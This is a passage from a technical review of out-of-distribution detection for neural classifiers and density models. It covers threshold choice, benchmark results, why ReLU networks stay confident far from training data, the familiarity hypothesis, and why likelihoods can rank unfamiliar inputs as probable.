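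Accepting 95 per cent of normal inputs is a convention that ignores how much harm mistakes do. Chow's rule accounts for this by abstaining when the expected harm from an error exceeds the harm from abstaining. If an error is 20 times as harmful as an abstention, the classifier abstains when its top probability is below 0.95, so it abstains on both inputs in the worked example. If an error is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 0.90 and the classifier answers both.

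The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar inputs. Let q be the probability that an input is OOD, given its score. A system should flag the input when q times the harm of missing an OOD input exceeds (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm. But q depends on how common OOD inputs are, and neither the network nor its held-out data contains that information.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1 per cent are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs, and its FPR@95 is 60 per cent.

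| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD inputs | 40 | 60 |
| 9,900 normal inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 40 of the 535 alarms, about 7 per cent, are real. Because the detector catches 40 OOD inputs but raises 495 false alarms, it is worth having only if missing an OOD input is at least 12 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a tenth of the inputs were OOD, almost half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

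Hendrycks and Gimpel for this reason reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) alongside AUROC. AUPR summarises what share of alarms are real as the threshold moves, so it depends on how rare the targets are. They trained a classifier on six subjects of Reuters news and tested it on a set in which 4.5 per cent of the stories were on two other subjects. The AUROC was 0.92 and the AUPR was 0.56.

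Engineers could also tune the threshold on examples of what might go wrong, but they rarely know what that will be. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether such knowledge is necessary. Like Guérin and colleagues, they aimed to reject wrong predictions, and tested two networks on each of three image collections against nine threats, ranging from new classes to adversarial attacks. They tried four scores, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of data:

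- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images plus examples of the threat to come;
- ordinary images plus examples of the eight other threats;
- ordinary images plus examples of all nine.

Knowing the threat in advance worked best. Adding the other eight threats did not make up for not knowing it, and once they were included, adding the right one made no significant difference. The eight threats ranged from heavily altered images that the network still classified correctly to invisible changes that caused errors. This variety spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so the resulting threshold did not suit any single threat. Dang and colleagues advise engineers who don't know the threat to use only ordinary images, with the network's own mistakes as the examples to reject.

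The definition of a good threshold also mattered. They first maximised F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are real errors. In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a monitor that rejected everything. They then tried the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted, which is zero for such a monitor. Thresholds chosen this way beat the 95 per cent convention on both balanced measures, although they rejected more correct predictions. But the geometric mean ignores how rare errors are, so the monitor of a system that seldom errs could raise even more needless alarms than in the example above. The study compares options by rank across experiments, so it shows which one tends to win but not by how much.

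### Standings on near and far inputs

Benchmark results depend heavily on how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the known classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide their test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. For ImageNet, they based the division on how well detectors performed on each set. The near group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 980 other classes from the parent collection, ImageNet-21k. The far group contains plant photographs from iNaturalist, a set of textures and the varied OpenImage-O set. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50.

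| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH, which simplifies the features before computing an energy-type score, did much better than softmax on the far sets but only slightly better on the near ones. Its lead did not carry over to other networks. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a version of ASH had an average FPR@95 of 91 per cent, the worst of all the scores. On near inputs, nearest neighbours was the best post-hoc score for CIFAR-10 but did worse than softmax for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best everywhere.

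Better networks have since improved the figures considerably. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong network with 305 million parameters. The next table compares the best of the 21 detectors on each test with Müller and Hein's results for a smaller network, ConvNeXtV2-B. All figures are FPR@95 in per cent.

| Test set | Group | ConvNeXtV2-B, softmax | ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ | EVA02-L, best of 21 |
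|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 60.1 | 46.9 | 33.1 |
| NINCO | near | 41.4 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
| Textures | far | 47.4 | 26.5 | 21.2 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 24.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | far | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The last column slightly overstates achievable performance, because it uses the best detector for each kind of input, which nobody can pick in advance. Textures now looks harder than NINCO, but some of its images show ImageNet classes, and the test counts accepting those images as an error.

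The choice of network often matters more than the choice of score. With Mahalanobis++, one large network had an average FPR@95 of 36 per cent when trained on ImageNet alone and 19 per cent when first trained on ImageNet-21k. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DINOv3, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images. A more elaborate detector had an AUROC 0.093 higher than the Mahalanobis distance on the smallest version, but only 0.005 higher on the largest. Near inputs were still harder to detect with the largest version, which had an AUROC of 0.91 on NINCO and 0.87 on SSB-hard. Part of the gain from ImageNet-21k may be an artefact, since that dataset probably includes the classes that SSB-hard treats as unknown.

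Rozumnyi and colleagues' new test, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is much harder than any in the table. They started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the thousand classes, and kept the 655 that annotators could identify as something else. ImageNet labels one of them "electric ray", but it shows a Denison barb, another kind of fish. Even the best pairing of a trained classifier and a detector accepted 64 per cent of the images as normal. These images are close to a worst case, because people had already mistaken them all for a known class.

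Models that match images to text did somewhat better when they had a list of names for things outside the known classes. With about 20,000 names suggested by a language model, the best of them accepted 51 per cent of images from unknown classes. This fell to 6 per cent when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the 522 unknown classes. The image features are therefore good enough to separate most of these objects, but the detector lacks the right names. Models of this kind also do worse on near inputs than on far ones. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 61 per cent of NINCO, a near dataset, and 18 per cent of Textures, a far one.

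In object detection, where a network must first draw a box around an object, AUROC and FPR@95 can miss failures. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that networks locate near unknown objects, which resemble the known classes, more easily than far ones, but mistake them for known objects more often. A network may draw no box around a far object, so the object gets no score. In one existing test, a network drew no box in 59 per cent of the images, and neither measure counted those images.

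Some published gains come from fitting part of the detector to OOD examples. Zhang and colleagues found that training on extra outlier images helped mainly when the test images resembled them. Lee and Kang fitted detectors either to other images from the OOD set used for testing or only to images from different OOD sets. A linear detector fitted to ImageNet features had an AUROC of 0.99 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.95 and 0.75, the latter below the 0.81 that VarRatio achieved without any OOD examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular image collection. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not inflate results in this way, but a detector with more fitted parameters should be tested on a collection that was not used for fitting.

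## Why classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

Detection scores computed from a classifier work only if the network becomes less confident, or produces unusual features, when an input is unlike its training data, and ordinary training guarantees neither. The structure of many networks forces their confidence up on inputs far from the training data. Detection can also fail on photographs of unknown objects, because training does little to make a network learn what distinguishes them from known ones.

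### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that these networks assign some class a probability close to 1 when the input moves far enough away in almost any direction.

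For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its logits are

f(x) = Vx + a,

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. When a unit switches, V and a change. A network has finitely many units, hence finitely many on-off patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, which is one with flat sides and no dents.

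Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a ray from the origin. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions to cross, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region for good. There the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is that class's row of V. The class with the largest v_k · x eventually wins, and its lead over any other class j is

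α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j).

The first part grows in proportion to the distance, while the second is fixed. Softmax gives the highest-scoring class a probability of 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum has one term for each other class and the lead is the difference between the two classes' logits. As the leads grow, the sum approaches zero and the probability approaches one.

Suppose a network has two classes, the constants are equal, and the lead grows by 0.1 per unit of distance.

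| Distance | Lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The theorem's one condition on the weights is that V has no two identical rows in any region. If the two leading classes shared a row, the gap between their scores would stop growing, and the confidence would level off below one. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. "Almost any direction" excludes only directions in which two different rows give exactly the same value.

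Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help. Softmax is often softened by dividing all logits by a constant, but dividing by 10 only moves the distance at which the example network reaches 0.993 from 50 to 500. Chow's reject option, which withholds a prediction when the top probability is below a threshold, also fails because the top probability exceeds any threshold below one as distance grows.

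Some other classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms, one for each training example, and each term falls off as e^(−γd²) with distance d from its example. With γ = 1, the term is 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. Far from all the examples, every logit is therefore close to zero and all classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues also proved this and called for neural networks with the same property.

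### Training a network to doubt noise

Each pixel in an image has a value between 0 and 1, so the ray soon leaves the set of possible images and the theorem does not directly apply. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network was 99.9 per cent confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1, which gives values outside the permitted range. When they forced the values back into that range, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident about 99.9 per cent of the images.

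One remedy adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network's highest log-probability on each one. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the variant that makes the network most confident, and applies the penalty to that variant. The table shows the average top probability for three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

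| Test images | Standard training | Noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.10. ACET brought confidence on altered noise almost down to that level without reducing accuracy on ordinary test images. It also greatly lowered confidence on house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other everyday objects and animals. The behaviour that the theorem describes remained. Scaling noise by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9 per cent confidence, though far fewer of those images kept a high confidence once their pixels were back in range.

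Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) later dealt more thoroughly with inputs far from the training data in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They add an extra class whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. If the features grow tenfold, the ordinary logits grow about tenfold and the extra one about a hundredfold, so the extra class ends up with the largest logit in almost every direction. They also point out that the problem does not arise in networks with layer normalisation, which keeps the logits bounded by rescaling each input's features.

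Transformers normally include layer normalisation, which bounds the logits, so the theorem does not cover many current networks. Bounded logits can still give high confidence, since with two classes a lead of 10 is enough for 0.99995, but the lead need not keep growing as inputs move further from the training data. If transformers are also confident about unfamiliar photographs, the cause must be something other than this distance.

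### Features that training gives no reason to learn

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to what classifiers learn. Training rewards a network only for telling its known classes apart, not for representing anything else about an image, including whatever would show that the image belongs to none of them. On their account, a distance score therefore measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what an OOD detector should measure, and changing the formula for the score can't fix this.

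A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, classified 95 per cent of test images correctly. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because the task had not required it to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

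These are extreme cases, because a network can separate two or three classes using very few features, while one with a thousand classes has to represent far more. Li and colleagues therefore examined four networks trained on ImageNet, two of them transformers, to find out whether the useful information was missing or the detectors failed to use it.

They first trained a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on the features of both normal and OOD images. No real detector has the OOD images in advance. They attributed the oracle's errors on held-out images to indistinguishable features. They then gave the Mahalanobis distance some of the same advantage by restricting it to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in feature space that worked best for each OOD set. The improvement measures the harm done by irrelevant features. Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the restricted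 distance 0.87 and the oracle 0.90. The ordinary distance then falls 0.25 short of a perfect score of 1, with 0.10 due to indistinguishable features, 0.12 to irrelevant features and 0.03 to other flaws in the distance.

Restricting the directions used by the distance score raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. Much of the information needed to detect novelty was therefore present, but the distance score had obscured it with unrelated variation. The most useful directions also differed between OOD sets. For a small transformer, the directions that best revealed the new classes in ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

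Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features of one layer, and a more flexible classifier might separate images that it cannot. Its error may also be too low because, like the detectors that Lee and Kang fitted to OOD images, it may partly have learned to recognise a particular image collection, which would not help it detect novelty elsewhere. The split is therefore a rough guide to where detection fails. The dog experiment is cleaner evidence that features can be missing, because all its images come from one collection.

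### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Softmax probabilities estimate P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the input, while an input's familiarity depends on P(X), how often such inputs occur. The two can vary independently. For example, removing nine tenths of the hairless cats from a training set would make pictures of them about ten times rarer without changing the correct probability of "cat" for such a picture. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) takes up this argument from Li and colleagues. It notes that the best possible detector applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), and that a classifier's uncertainty does not depend on those densities alone.

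The mismatch produces errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these images, even though they come from the training distribution. Logit scores separated them from the new classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the scores did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

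*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. The classifiers had low confidence in 93 per cent of their mistakes on normal images, and the scores of these images overlapped with those of OOD images. A detector meant to find new classes would therefore also flag many misclassified images from known classes.

Across the 14 ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested, softmax scores accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones (FPR@95). A score with no information would accept 95 per cent of both, so softmax scores do carry some information. The transformers also failed. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 was 77 per cent with a ResNet-50 and 56 per cent with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer.

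Li and colleagues found the same weakness in BART, a language model they trained on the Multi-NLI data set to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96 per cent of normal test pairs. Detectors using the logit scores accepted as familiar 95 to 96 per cent of sentence pairs from SNLI, a data set based on image captions, which is no better than using random scores. They also accepted 83 to 88 per cent of pairs from QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

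The missed alarms on the SNLI caption pairs may be harmless. SNLI has the same task and the same three answers as the training data, so the change is mainly covariate shift, and a model can classify such pairs correctly without detecting that they come from a different source. An operator who cares about wrong answers would need to know BART's accuracy on these pairs before counting the missed alarms as a failure. The Wikipedia pairs are a better test because their task is different.

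### Combining scores and training on outliers

Li and colleagues tested whether combining distances with logits detects more unfamiliar inputs than either does alone. They added a normalised Mahalanobis distance to a normalised softmax score, and also tried ViM, a more elaborate combination. Adding the scores helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, and ViM did not consistently beat the single scores. The network computes its logits from the features, so where the features of a dog and a cat coincide, the logits coincide too, and combining the scores cannot tell the two apart.

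Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training against a large auxiliary collection of outliers, on the grounds that varied images and text are available in enormous quantities. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the network minimises

average loss on normal images + α × average loss on outliers,

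where the target for an outlier is an equal probability for every class. With ten classes, a network that gives an outlier the probability 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. If it gives each class 0.10, the loss falls to 2.30, the minimum. The method resembles Hein and colleagues' use of noise, but real images can teach a network about much subtler differences.

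Hendrycks and colleagues reported significantly better detection in both language and vision, including of anomalies unlike any in training. Li and colleagues' network got better at detecting most new classes, but not handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outlier photographs. It also became less accurate under covariate shift. That loss of accuracy is acceptable if the system hands every unusual image to a person, but the better detection doesn't justify it if the system has to keep working in fog.

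Training on outliers doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the training data either. In a two-dimensional example, Rashid and colleagues found that confidence fell as inputs moved away from the training data, then rose again further out. The outliers influence the network's outputs in the regions they cover, but beyond them the outputs depend on the network's linear pieces.

An "unknown" class lets a network indicate that no label fits, but it catches new objects only if they resemble the examples of unknowns used in training. Li and colleagues showed this in a test with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, using a language model to measure how closely each test class was related to the training classes. A hamster is closer to a porcupine than to a cup or a skyscraper, which were examples of unknowns, so porcupine was a reasonable label for it. Developers can collect better examples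 when the unknowns have something in common, such as a few known types of sensor fault. Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where each unknown is different.

### Why more data can make an ensemble worse

Bayesian methods, like ensembles, rely on disagreement between several plausible versions of a model. But as normal data accumulate, fewer versions remain plausible. In the limit, only one setting of the parameters may be left, and disagreement is then zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore cannot measure how likely an input is to be unfamiliar.

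To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues took the features of a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range of plausible parameters narrowed and detection got worse. The Bayesian method gradually lost its advantage over a single ordinary network, but did not become worse than one.

The experiment is limited because all the plausible versions shared the same features and differed only in the last layer, whereas the members of a normal ensemble can learn different features. Because of this difference, Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty on top of fixed features, and suggest that ensembles must explore different representations to achieve more.

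Papers from 2026 have largely accepted the criticism of epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects OOD detection as a test of its method, because people can disagree about the label of a familiar image and agree about an unfamiliar one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) still uses OOD detection to compare ways to calculate uncertainty, but warns that ReLU classifiers can be overconfident and does not claim that any of these scores is always reliable.

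*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) objects to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. It proves that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with data from the training distribution and goes away only with a different kind of observation. An ensemble's disagreement can fall to zero while this uncertainty remains. For example, a cat-dog classifier should still be uncertain about aeroplanes after training on a billion pictures of cats and dogs, but the members of an ensemble may agree about them. If Young is right, Li and colleagues' result is more about the standard way of estimating uncertainty than about uncertainty itself.

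### How far larger networks help

Networks trained on more varied data learn more features, and some of these will separate new classes from old ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend extensive pretraining over many classes for classifiers used for detection, but they argue that this does not remove the problem. They tested 12 networks of increasing size, and even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2 the oracle had an error of more than 5 per cent on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical scores consistently performed worse than the oracle, and choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance would have recovered much of the gap.

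More recent networks look far better on the same images. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best of 21 detectors on EVA02-L accepted only 19 per cent of ImageNet-OOD as familiar. But as with SSB-hard, the "unknown" classes come from ImageNet-21k, whose labels EVA02-L had trained on. Li and colleagues had already found that detection rose suddenly among networks with this kind of pretraining, while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Such pretraining helps in practice, because a system trained on more classes will meet fewer unfamiliar ones, but these results are weak evidence that the network would detect a class absent from all its training data.

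Increasing model size helped only a little on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best detector wrongly accepted 80 per cent of the images with a ResNet-50 and 64 per cent with DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters.

Higher accuracy doesn't reliably bring better detection either. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 networks, softmax detection improved almost in step with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75 per cent. Above that, results on ImageNet-OOD varied much more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared networks trained in many different ways and found that detection, averaged over methods, first rose and then fell as accuracy increased. The effect depended strongly on the combination of detector and training method. An engineer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one should therefore test the detector again.

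### Detecting the absence of the familiar

If these scores measure the wrong thing, their frequent success needs an explanation. On EVA02-L, the best detector accepts only about 1 per cent of iNaturalist's plants, which is hard to attribute to luck. Three years before Li and colleagues' paper, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that the maximum logit score mostly detects that familiar features are missing from an image, not that new ones are present.

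A network's features respond to patterns that helped it classify the training images, such as fur or wheels. The logit of a class is the sum of the features that count towards that class. An unknown object usually activates fewer of these features, so even its highest logit is low. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, and images of the four unseen classes activated about six.

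To check that these features belonged to the object and not the background, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains. They identified the features that responded to the object by blurring everything inside its marked outline in each photograph and recording which features weakened. They then tested the network on 857 pictures of seven kinds of object it had not been trained on, such as cats and sofas. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, the absence of object features that normally support the chosen class accounted for 83 per cent of the shortfall. Across all the pictures, such features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

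They derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each:

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.88, against 0.60 for the distance, and it won on the four other data sets as well.
- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
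- Training on additional labelled classes should improve detection by making the features more informative. For a network with ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score ignored the logits of the added classes.

Later results have weakened the first piece of evidence. Images with few active features have short feature vectors, so they tend to look normal under the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. After Müller and Hein corrected for this, the distance detected unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum logit on average. A lack of familiar features therefore explains why the maximum logit works, but the active features also contain useful information.

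The result for additional classes may be the most useful. Li and colleagues put cups and skyscrapers in a single "unknown" class, so their network only had to learn what the two shared that keyboards and porcupines lacked. Dietterich and Guyer's network learned more specialised features because it had to tell 80 extra classes apart. In both cases, the test classes were new to the network. Someone with a large collection of labelled outliers should probably train on the separate labels rather than merge them into one class.

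The hypothesis also predicts where detection will fail. A known object behind a tree may raise a false alarm. A picture that contains both a familiar and an unfamiliar object will pass as normal, because the familiar one activates its usual features. An attacker could probably alter an unknown object to activate those features too. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake new categories for the known ones they closely resemble. The network in Li and colleagues' experiment made this mistake with dogs, which had every feature it used to recognise a cat.

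Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation with a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction and ignored a rod held that way. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation present in training.

The familiarity hypothesis and Li and colleagues' argument are compatible. Unfamiliar objects usually lack familiar features, so a score that measures this lack is a useful proxy for novelty. Its usefulness depends on which unfamiliar inputs the classifier receives. For example, an ImageNet classifier with a logit score may work well for keeping scanned documents out of a photo archive but poorly for finding a new species of beetle among known ones.

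### Information that detectors fail to use

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is the most direct reply to Li and colleagues, by an independent researcher who found the problem by accident. Balachandran was testing a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than chance. The low score came from a mistake in the test, not a fundamental failure of detection. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them to learn what was normal, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

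Such mistakes are unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' findings. Balachandran developed a check for this error and applied it to 24 standard pairings of normal and OOD data. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, a pairing that is hard but not faulty.

The corrected tests supported part of their argument. In 19 settings from seven data sets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the OOD class detected it with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted to normal data alone matched the linear classifier, though the Mahalanobis distance came close on memos, scoring 0.937 against 0.985. Rozumnyi and colleagues' image-text models could similarly pick out most of the unknown objects once they were given the right names. In these cases, the features contain the evidence needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the detector lacks information about which features to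 use.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Li et al., 2026) notes that layers built only for the known classes need not preserve the information that distinguishes an unknown object. It therefore recommends using features from before those layers. In networks that locate objects in images, it takes them from the last stage of the general image-processing part. This could recover information that later layers discard, but it doesn't identify which of the recovered features matter. The paper acknowledges that a distance score dilutes evidence that lies in only a few directions.

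## Scoring by likelihood, and why novel inputs can look probable

A classifier's scores are a poor guide to how common an input is. A more direct method is to fit a probability density p(x) to the normal inputs and flag any new input whose density is low. Bishop's 1994 paper on novelty detection took this approach. The method needs no labels, so it also suits tasks without a classifier.

A density is probability per unit of volume. Multiplying it by the volume of a small region gives the probability that an input falls there. An input's likelihood is the density that a model gives to it.

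Images have thousands of pixel values, and good density models for them arrived only with deep neural networks. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A normalising flow such as Glow learns an invertible map f that turns images into Gaussian noise. Its density follows from

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

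where p_noise is the density of the noise and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x.

### House numbers that look more probable than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one image collection and computed the densities it assigned to another. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

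| Training data | Held-out images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, which means a density about 2^3300 times higher. A detector that flags low-density images would miss almost all the house-number images.

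The same thing happened with house numbers shown to a model of celebrity faces, and with house numbers and both CIFAR collections shown to a model of ImageNet. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a third kind of generative model, also failed on the pairs in the table. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A Glow model trained on house numbers does give CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers, so the effect occurs in only one direction. Images of a single colour got the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Samples drawn from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

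### Simple inputs and the difference between density and mass

Part of the explanation is that some data are easier to predict than others. If OOD inputs come from a distribution Q and the model is P, their average negative log-likelihood is

H(Q) + D(Q‖P),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out it is, and D is relative entropy. Inputs drawn from P itself have an average of H(P). OOD inputs therefore look more probable, on average, whenever D(Q‖P) is smaller than H(P) − H(Q). A simple collection of images can meet this condition because its entropy is low, even if it looks nothing like the training data.

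Suppose P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is 0.32 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), but the entropy of Q is 0.69 nats lower than that of P. Draws from Q therefore have a log-density under P that is on average 0.375 nats higher than that of draws from P. Over a thousand independent dimensions, this adds up to 375 nats.

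House numbers have a similar relation to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two collections have similar average pixel values, but that the house numbers vary less. An approximation based on these variances predicts that a simplified version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere will give house numbers a higher density, whatever its parameters. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the density of both collections.

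The most extreme case is the origin of a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions. The log-density at x is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin, so the origin is the densest point. But each squared coordinate averages 1, so a typical sample lies at a distance of about √1000 = 31.6, where the log-density is 500 nats lower. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^999, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 31.6. About 95 per cent of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0. Almost none fall near the origin, because the region there has so little volume, yet scoring by density ranks the origin as the most normal input possible.

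Coin tosses behave the same way. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that the coin lands heads more often than that.

### Densities depend on the coordinates

Probability densities also depend on which quantity is used to describe the data, even in one dimension. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are equally likely to have any length from one to two metres. Measured per metre of side, every cube has the same probability density. Measured per cubic metre of volume, the largest cubes have a quarter of the density of the smallest, because a small change in the side of a large cube changes its volume more. A detector that uses volume would therefore rate the large cubes as more unusual, while one that uses side length would not.

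Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even exact densities can fail to identify anomalies. Whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how it is recorded, so they require that a detector with unlimited data give the same answer under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density scores fail this requirement because, under mild conditions, some change of coordinates gives every input the same density, and another gives each input almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Anomalies may therefore have high densities even in a representation where the normal data form a perfect Gaussian.

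In another of their examples, black pixels of varying shades are about a thousand times as common as white ones, but the black shades occupy a thousand times as much of the space of possible colours. The two groups therefore have the same density, although a person would pick out the white pixels at once.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose coordinates that would mislead a detector. But pixel values depend on how a camera maker tuned the sensor and how software compressed and resized the image, and nobody made those choices to give strange objects low densities.

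### Detection needs an alternative

The best possible detector would use the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p(x), but a density model supplies only the denominator. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

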